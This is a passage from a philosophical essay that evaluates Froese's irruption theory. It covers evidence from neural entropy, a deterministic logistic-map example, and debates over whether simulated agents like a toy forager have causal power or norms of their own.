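In *Irruption and Absorption*, Froese lists broken detailed balance, irreversibility and the diversity of states as measures that researchers are developing to track mental effort and awareness. Irruption theory also needs evidence that brain activity has become harder to predict from its past, and an increase in any of these measures does not establish that.

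### A deterministic source of uncertainty

Even a high entropy rate is compatible with determinism. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and keep applying the rule

x → 4x(1 − x),

which mathematicians call the logistic map. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.922, 0.289, 0.822, 0.585, 0.971 and 0.113. Now suppose an instrument records only whether x is in the left half of the range, below 0.5, or in the right half. Including the starting number, the record reads L R R L R R R L. For almost all starting numbers, a record like this has the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses. Each step adds exactly 1 bit of new uncertainty.

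To see why, write x as sin²(πy/2), where y is also between 0 and 1. The rule then doubles y if y is at most ½, and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2y. Either way, it stretches half of the range of y over the whole range. The first reading narrows the starting value of y down to half of the range, the second to a quarter, and the tenth to an interval of length 1/1024. The next reading depends on which half of that interval contains the starting value. If all starting values of y are equally likely, each half has the same chance, however many readings we already have.

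Anyone who knew x exactly could predict every reading. The readings are uncertain because the instrument records so little about x. A computer stores x to a limited number of digits, so the sequence of values must eventually repeat, but a short recording would not reveal this. Brain recordings also leave out most of the brain's activity, so an unpredictable recording does not show that the brain is undetermined.

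A deterministic system can also produce *increases* in entropy that accompany motivation, which Froese could say are the evidence he relies on. If we replace the 4 in the logistic map with 3.2, x typically ends up alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799, and the entropy rate falls to 0. We could put this map inside a forager and let hunger raise the multiplier from 3.2 to 4. Whenever the forager was hungry, its internal signal would become much less predictable, as irruption theory predicts for a motivated agent, even though a fixed rule determined every step.

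### Entropy across states of consciousness

Froese cites research that finds less neural entropy in dreamless sleep than in waking, and more under psychedelic drugs. Other studies report that brain activity becomes more variable when people classify sounds they can barely hear, and that neural entropy rises when a visual task requires them to track more features. He gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so his review shows the direction of these effects but not their size or reliability.

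Froese links the findings about consciousness to motivation by assuming that a person's level of consciousness sets a lower limit on their motivation. This is plausible for dreamless sleep. It is less helpful for psychedelics, since people who take them need not be more motivated than usual, and the drug is an obvious physical cause of the change. The harder tasks probably require more effort, which fits his interpretation, but they also give the brain more to process.

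Froese later warned that researchers who treat diverse brain activity as a sign of greater awareness may be confusing awareness with the greater agency it makes possible. The distinction is reasonable, but absorption is supposed to offset irruption, so his later theory predicts no particular overall change in entropy until someone can measure agency and awareness separately.

### The readiness potential

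The readiness potential is a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain before a voluntary movement. Many people have taken it as evidence against free will, because the brain seems to prepare the movement before the person decides to make it. Schurger and colleagues doubt that the build-up causes the movement. One alternative is that brain activity drifts up and down, and a movement begins when it happens to cross a threshold.

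We can build a simple version with the logistic map. A counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 whenever the map reads "right" and down by 1 whenever the map reads "left", but never below 0. When the counter reaches 10, a finger moves. If we line up many runs at the moment of movement and average them, the average rises steadily towards that moment, because the counter is always at 9 one step before the movement, at 8 two steps before, and lower on average before that. This looks like preparation for a movement, although the counter was only drifting.

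So the noise that triggers a movement may be deterministic. The example is also a reason to be cautious about Froese's claim that the agent's involvement increases these fluctuations. If large fluctuations trigger movements, we will find large fluctuations whenever people move, whatever caused the fluctuations. To support irruption theory, researchers would have to show that the fluctuations grow when people are more strongly motivated, even when no movement follows.

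### Brains out of step

Researchers can also record the brain activity of two people at once as they interact. Most researchers expect the two brains to synchronise more as the people engage more with each other, but results have been mixed. Froese, Loh and Putri (2024), in *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, suggest that irruptions may be part of the reason. If involvement raises the entropy of each person's brain activity, it should also make the activity of the two brains less similar from moment to moment.

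They illustrate this with a simulation instead of new human data. Each simulated brain has 10 oscillators, which stand for groups of neurons with a regular rhythm. The oscillators pull one another into step, with a strength of 1 within a brain and 0.5 between brains. Their natural frequencies range from 39 to 41 in one condition and from 30 to 50 in the other, which represents greater involvement. Over 1,000 runs of each condition, the average correlation between the two brains was 0.32 with the narrow range and 0.045 with the wide one. The correlation within each brain also fell by more than half.

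We would expect this whatever made the oscillators' frequencies differ, since oscillators that naturally run at different speeds are harder to synchronise. The result also doesn't depend on indeterminism, because once the oscillators have their frequencies, the standard equations for such a system fix everything they do next. Froese, Loh and Putri call the simulation "only the most minimal proof of concept", which seems fair.

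Froese, Loh and Putri find some support for the theory in research on musicians playing duets. When one musician briefly departs from the duet, the players' brains are relatively synchronised, and they become less so as the two work to play together again. But Froese, Loh and Putri also suggest that involvement may sometimes cancel out the synchrony that interaction produces, and that researchers may not have published results that contradicted their expectations. Both suggestions could be true, but they make the theory compatible with more synchrony, less synchrony or no change. A better test would measure involvement independently of synchrony and check whether entropy rises in each brain.

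### What would favour irruption

Suppose that better studies did find that entropy rises reliably with motivation. Irruption would be only one of several explanations.

| Explanation | Why entropy would rise with motivation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | A change such as greater arousal makes small differences in the brain grow faster | More precise measurements allow better short-term predictions |
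| Unmeasured causes | Hormones, breathing or muscle tension change, but the recording leaves them out | Activity becomes more predictable when we record them too |
| Ordinary physical chance | A change in the body makes its random processes noisier | The body's physical state accounts for the amount of noise |
| Irruption | The motivation itself makes the body less predictable | Some extra unpredictability remains after we allow for everything physical |

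The prediction in the last row can be stated more exactly. Let B be the complete present state of a person's body and surroundings, and B′ the state a moment later. Write H(B′ | B) for the uncertainty about B′ that remains when we know B. Irruption theory then predicts that

H(B′ | B, strong motivation) > H(B′ | B, weak motivation).

The other explanations predict that the two sides are equal, because motivation adds no information once we know the complete physical state. But if B is only a brain recording, all four explanations allow the left side to be larger. The human studies that Froese cites compare incomplete recordings, so they cannot distinguish irruption from the alternatives. Froese and colleagues' own Participation Criterion requires that distinction.

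The ideal experiment would put a person in the same complete physical state twice, once with a strong motivation and once with a weak one. No experimenter can do this, and if motivation supervenes on the physical state, it is impossible even in principle. That leaves the comparison with quantum probabilities, which nobody has yet made.

An experiment could still provide some evidence. Researchers could randomly give people strong or weak reasons to do the same task, keeping their movements and what they see the same, then try to predict their brain activity from its past. They could add arousal, breathing, eye movements and muscle tension to the prediction one at a time. If the difference in prediction error between the groups shrank towards zero, the added measurements would explain it and irruption theory would lose its support. If the difference levelled off well above zero in several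 laboratories, irruption would become more plausible, although an unknown physical cause might still be responsible.

Before such an experiment, defenders of irruption theory would need to specify where in the body entropy should rise, and when. An archer who badly wants to hit the target tries to keep her arm steady, but on a simple reading of the theory, her activity should become less regular. Froese could answer that the increase occurs in her brain, or that her well-trained body corrects it before it reaches her arm. Either answer could be right, but it would count as a prediction only if he gave it before seeing the results.

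Researchers could also test their methods on deterministic simulations, where they know there are no irruptions to find. The forager whose hunger changes the multiplier in its logistic map would be a good test case. If a method applied only to the forager's left-or-right record indicated an irruption whenever the forager was hungry, it would probably give the same kind of false positive with people.

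## Whether a simulated agent causes anything

When we use the forager to test a method for detecting irruptions, we treat it as a model of a living agent. Some people also treat a simulated agent as an agent in its own right. We need to distinguish these uses, because a good model of an agent need not be an agent.

The distinction matters even for a perfect simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines "ancestor simulations" that imitate the lives of thousands of people, including what happens in their brains at the level of neurons or below (Beisbart 2014, *Are We Sims?*). Historians could learn a lot from such a simulation whether or not anybody existed in it.

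### What a deterministic model can prove

Di Paolo, Jason Noble and Seth Bullock compare simulation models to thought experiments in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*. In both, we make some assumptions and work out what follows from them. They call simulations opaque because it may not be obvious why the results follow. The forager is hardly opaque, since we can tell from the formula 2θ − 10 whether it survives. Barandiaran and Egbert's tumbling cell is much more opaque, since we can know all its equations and still have no idea which starting points it will survive from.

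*Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* quotes the philosopher Mark Bedau, who thinks that armchair analysis is inconclusive in such cases and that we can find out what follows only by running the simulation. According to Beisbart (2021), Paul Humphreys holds, roughly, that simulations are opaque because nobody can know all the computational steps between input and output.

Simulations are opaque, so getting the expected result doesn't yet explain anything. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock recommend experimenting on the simulation until we have a theory of why it behaves as it does, and then comparing that theory with theories about the world.

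A modeller can use a deterministic model to prove that certain assumptions are enough to produce a certain result, and so refute a claim that the result is impossible. For example, the modified forager turns back while it can still get home. It is a counterexample to the claim that only an indeterministic agent could always get home when the wind has carried it somewhere still within reach of home. It doesn't show that any bacterium works this way, and it can't show that living agents are deterministic, because the modeller assumed determinism. Froese can accept everything proved with such a model and still deny that bodies are like it.

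If the simulation is only a model, our question about norms is about the organism it describes. Suppose the chemistry of a real cell obeyed Barandiaran and Egbert's equations exactly. We could then ask whether the cell's norms affect its movement, whether or not anything in the computer was an agent. The arguments of Froese, Kim, and List and Menzies would apply to the cell unchanged.

### Searle's rainstorm

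*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle, gives the best-known argument against finding minds in computers. Searle imagines himself in a room, following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. His answers convince Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, but he doesn't understand a word of it. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, and he thinks simulating a brain in detail would not help. He sees no more reason to expect simulated understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched.

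Similarly, we could say that the forager never eats. Its food is a cell number, and arriving there changes another number to 10.

Searle can accept that the computer itself has effects, since the chips that store the forager's energy affect other chips and the screen. He also allows that a machine could understand if it had causal powers equal to a brain's. But he argues that a machine doesn't get those powers just by running the right program.

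A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, because being wet depends on actual water, but a simulated calculator really does add. David Chalmers explained the difference in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) with the idea of an organisational invariant, a property that depends only on the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts. Wetness isn't such a property, but Chalmers argues that consciousness is. If having norms is also an organisational invariant, a simulation with the right organisation would have norms. The rainstorm example doesn't settle whether it is.

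### Causal power in the hardware

Integrated information theory gives a more technical reason for doubting that simulated agents cause anything. On this theory, a system exists in its own right to the extent that it has causal power over itself. To measure this power, we set the system's physical parts to each of their possible states and see how far the parts, taken together, constrain one another's past and future states. A program is not a physical part, so all the causal power belongs to the hardware.

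Graham Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to small examples in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), comparing a network of simple logical units with a basic computer that simulated it perfectly. By the theory's measure, the network formed a single integrated system, whereas the computer broke up into many small ones, whatever it was simulating. By the same reasoning, a simulated forager has no causal power of its own.

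We saw earlier that typing 8 over the forager's energy of 5 changes its next move. For Woodward, this is enough to make the energy a cause. Integrated information theorists can accept that the move changes, but they deny that being able to manipulate a variable makes it part of something with causal power *for itself*. That requirement is much stronger than Woodward's, and the theory behind it is controversial. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Anyone who rejects its account of existence can also reject its conclusion about computers.

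The verdict also depends on how ordinary computers are built, so it doesn't cover all artificial agents. A forager built as an electronic circuit, with the right physical feedback between its parts, might count as a cause.

### Why organicists think that machines borrow their norms

Organicists are biologists and philosophers who hold that we can't explain an organism by its parts alone. Their objection to simulated agents is different. They think a simulated agent may cause things, but that its norms come from whoever made it.

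The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that organisms are "closed to efficient causation". This means, roughly, that whatever makes an organism's parts is itself made by the organism. Enzymes make the cell's other components, and the cell also makes the enzymes. The forager makes nothing, and even in Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell, where A helps to produce more A, the cell doesn't produce the rule by which this happens.

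Rosen also claimed that no computer could fully simulate such a system. Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied in 2009 by expressing closure to efficient causation in the lambda calculus, a standard formalism for computable functions. They concluded that nothing in principle prevents simulating it, though they suspected that other features of life might be an obstacle. Even if they are right, an organicist can say that a simulation of closure is only a model of it.

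The biologist Johannes Jaeger (not the Jäger who criticised List and Menzies) contrasts organisms with algorithms in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023). An organism's goals come from its need to keep producing itself, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from outside. Organisms also have no separation between software and hardware, which computer engineers keep as separate as they can. And an algorithm works in a small world where somebody has already defined the problem, while an organism first has to find out what is relevant to it. The forager's world is extremely small. Its program has variables only for its energy and its distance from the food, so nothing else can ever matter to it.

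Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, agree that a machine's apparent agency really belongs to its makers. They think only cells and organisms made of cells can be agents, which excludes even viruses because they can't do anything without a host. They quote the anatomist Xavier Bichat's remark that physics has no distinction between the normal and the pathological, so they would presumably say that a forager with θ = 4 can malfunction only by its programmer's standards.

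They also argue that physicists study a system within a fixed space of possible states, but that living things create new kinds of possibility as they evolve. A fish's swim bladder, for example, gave bacteria a new place to live. In a simulation, the programmer usually fixes the list of variables before the first step. Adding real randomness would only make the state move unpredictably among the possibilities those variables already allow.

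This objection is less decisive than it looks. If we described the fish, the bladder and the bacteria by the positions and velocities of their atoms, the space of possible states would not need to change when the bladder evolved either. The new possibilities appear only if we describe the world in biological terms. Someone who allows a higher-level description of fish should also allow one of simulations. At that level, new kinds of pattern can appear in a computer's memory even though the number of memory cells stays the same.

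Soto and Sonnenschein conclude only that machines are *unlikely* to develop agency of their own, which seems to be about as much as their argument supports. They find agency in organisms and list ways in which organisms differ from machines, but they don't show which of these differences are necessary for agency.

### Virtual objects as digital objects

In *The Virtual and the Real* (2017), Chalmers also argues that virtual objects are real. He says that they can affect one another and the people who use them, and that only data structures in a computer have these effects. He concludes that virtual objects are those data structures, which he calls digital objects, and that they are as real as the computer that contains them.

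On this view, the forager is a small set of numbers physically stored in a chip. It can't move through space, but its energy affects its cell number, and both affect what an onlooker sees. Chalmers's critics Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman regard virtual objects as fictional instead. They compare the data structures to props in a game of make-believe, like a doll that stands for a baby. Props also have effects, so on either account something real in the computer causes the onlooker to see the forager turn round.

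This answers the charge that simulated agents cause nothing, but it doesn't show that they have norms. Chalmers accepts that a virtual calculator is a calculator but a virtual car isn't a car. Presumably a virtual meal isn't a meal either. Whether a virtual agent can have real norms depends on what norms require, and organicists and enactivists usually say they require a metabolism.

### Whether the metabolism can be simulated

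We can easily undo or prevent a death in the forager's world. After the forager with θ = 4 dies at step 10, we can mark it as alive again and change its energy from 0 to 10. It then walks from cell 2 out to cell 8, turns round, and dies at cell 4. If we instead delete line 3 of the program before the run begins, the same forager arrives home with an energy of −2, eats, and sets out again. The computer doesn't run short of anything when the number becomes negative.

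Starving would be bad for a bacterium even if somebody could later rebuild it molecule by molecule, so being able to undo a simulated death doesn't show that nothing was at stake. A better reason to doubt that anything is at stake for the forager is that its activity does nothing to keep it in existence as a data structure. The computer stores a dead forager's numbers as reliably as a live one's. The same is true of Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, where storing [A] = 0 takes as much memory as storing [A] = 7.57, even though the cell's limits of survival emerge from its reactions.

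A functionalist, who thinks that what matters is how a system works and not what it is made of, can answer that this argument identifies the cell with the wrong thing. A bacterium's atoms also survive its death. The bacterium dies when a pattern of activity ends, and in the simulated cell a pattern of activity ends when [A] reaches 0. The critic will reply that a bacterium's metabolism physically builds its membrane, whereas the simulated metabolism only updates a number that represents that process.

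The functionalist's case is stronger for Tierra, a simulated world that the biologist Thomas Ray created in the early 1990s. Its inhabitants were short programs that copied themselves and competed for the memory and processor time of the simulated computer they ran on. A program that lost its place in memory was really overwritten. But the programs didn't produce the memory they occupied or the power that kept it running.

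Margaret Boden's *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999) distinguishes three senses of metabolism. In the weakest sense, metabolism is only dependence on energy, and creatures like Ray's have it because they need electricity. In the second, it is storing energy and budgeting its use, which these creatures don't do but some robots could. In the strongest sense, which biologists usually mean, an organism uses its energy budget to build and maintain its own body. Boden thinks this excludes both virtual creatures and robots without a biochemistry. She takes metabolism in this strongest sense to be necessary for life, so she concludes that nothing in a computer's virtual world is alive.

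The forager only appears to budget its energy. That energy is a number, and the electricity that runs the program doesn't decrease when the number falls. Boden's argument therefore gives good reason to deny that the forager is alive. It doesn't prove that the forager has no norms, because norms might require some kind of self-maintenance without requiring a body. Functionalists and organicists disagree mostly about whether norms require a body.

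### Design principles for agents with norms of their own

Froese and Tom Ziemke approached the problem as a matter of design in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009). They accepted that robots could learn from moving about in the world, but objected that designers still supplied the values by which the robots' actions counted as good or bad. They proposed two requirements, which later researchers have used as a checklist:

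- **Constitutive autonomy:** the system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description".
- **Adaptivity:** the system must actively regulate its dealings with the environment in relation to a limit on its viability.

The modified forager comes fairly close to adaptivity, since it turns back when it might not get home. But the programmer set its limit of viability, and nothing it does generates its identity. A glider in the Game of Life, by contrast, arguably generates its own identity as a pattern on the grid but doesn't regulate anything. The phrase "at some level of description" allows for simulated agents, as long as the self-generated pattern doesn't have to be chemical.

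Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a value that doesn't depend on a task set by a designer. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it senses next. If A is the action and S′ the next sensor reading, the empowerment is

E = max I(S′; A),

where I is the information that the action carries about the reading, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Give the forager a sensor that reports its cell while it is alive, and suppose it could step either way. Between the food and the place where it dies, the two actions usually lead to two different readings, so its empowerment is 1 bit. When it is dead, it has no options and its empowerment is 0.

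The measure can also serve as a warning. At cell 5 with energy 5, the forager still has 1 bit if we look one step ahead, but 0 bits if we look five steps ahead, because by then it will be dead whatever it does.

Guckelsberger and Salge use empowerment to define death as the loss of all ability to recover without help. A switched-off robot is dead in this sense, even if its battery is full. They contrast this with a complete loss of organisation, which no outside help could reverse and which every neglected robot eventually suffers. The forager can die only in the first sense, since its numbers don't decay.

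Guckelsberger and Salge claim that a system which keeps its empowerment above zero achieves the self-maintenance that enactivists require. This seems too generous, because the forager with θ = 6 has options for as long as the program runs but never makes or repairs anything. They also concede that maximising empowerment doesn't by itself make an agent's existence precarious. The designer has to specify the danger, or it has to arise from the agent's dependence on its surroundings.

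### The free-energy answer

Because it is hard to build a machine that produces its own body, Di Paolo suggested giving robots habits instead. A habit such as smoking can keep itself going without helping the smoker survive, and it may disappear if the smoker stops practising it. An agent with a network of such habits would have something to maintain, and some situations would be better for its way of life than others.

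Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Froese ask in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) whether the free energy principle could provide the mathematics for this. According to the principle, organisms stay within the states they expect to be in by minimising free energy, which is an upper limit on surprise. Surprise measures how improbable a sensory state is for that kind of system.

For the forager with θ = 6, we can calculate surprise from how often it visits each cell. Cell 2, where it spends a quarter of its steps, has a surprise of 2 bits. Cell 4, where it spends an eighth, has 3 bits. Cell 6, where only the wind could take it, has infinite surprise. So avoiding surprise would keep this forager in its safe loop. But the forager with θ = 4 ends up dead at cell 2 and stays there for ever, so if we calculate surprise from its own long-run behaviour, being dead at cell 2 has zero surprise.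 To avoid this result, we have to define the forager's expected states as those in which it is alive, and then we have supplied the norm ourselves.

Kiverstein and colleagues recognise that minimising free energy is not enough for agency, because we can describe even two pendulums hanging from the same beam as inferring each other's motion. They call this "mere" active inference and contrast it with "adaptive" active inference, in which a system chooses between sequences of actions according to the free energy it expects each to lead to. It favours actions that should lead to its preferred outcomes and actions that reduce its uncertainty. They cite a simulated bacterium by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues that learned to move towards food in this way.

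A fixed program can choose between options in this way, so determinism is no obstacle. It is harder to explain where the preferences come from. Kiverstein and colleagues hope the preferences could come from an agent's habits and history, but they admit that most existing models specify in advance which sequences of actions the agent can consider. They also acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has built the models they need.

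They also discuss two criticisms. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argue that the mathematics applies only to systems whose interactions with the environment are symmetrical, whereas an agent must regulate its side of the interaction. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a system which keeps returning to a steady state forgets its history, whereas organisms develop and learn. Kiverstein and colleagues reply to the second criticism that some systems approach stable patterns without ever settling into them.

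The criticism about history doesn't apply to every deterministic simulation, because a program can store its past in its present state. The forager that learns from its narrow escapes would do this by changing θ.

Even if such models succeed, *The Problem of Meaning* is mostly about how to describe agents that have norms. A computer doesn't get wet when it solves the equations for rain, and for the same reason it doesn't necessarily acquire habits when it solves the equations for an agent that has them.

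### Whether noise would help

These objections would still apply if we made the simulation indeterministic by connecting the forager to a device that measures thermal noise. Searle would still say that the forager doesn't eat. Integrated information theorists would find much the same hardware with one noisy component added. Organicists would point out that the forager still produces no part of itself and that its programmer still decides what counts as death. If they are right, norms make no causal difference to a simulated agent because it has none of its own, whether or not the simulation is deterministic.

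If physics were instead deterministic, as it is on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, bacteria would still build their membranes and starve without food. Most of the organicists' reasons for attributing norms to them would therefore be unaffected, and Froese would have to say that these norms are real but make no difference as norms.

If Chalmers is right that the forager is a real digital object, its energy really helps cause it to turn for home. Kim disagrees with List and Menzies about whether its need to get home is also a cause, but neither side's answer depends on whether the forager is virtual.
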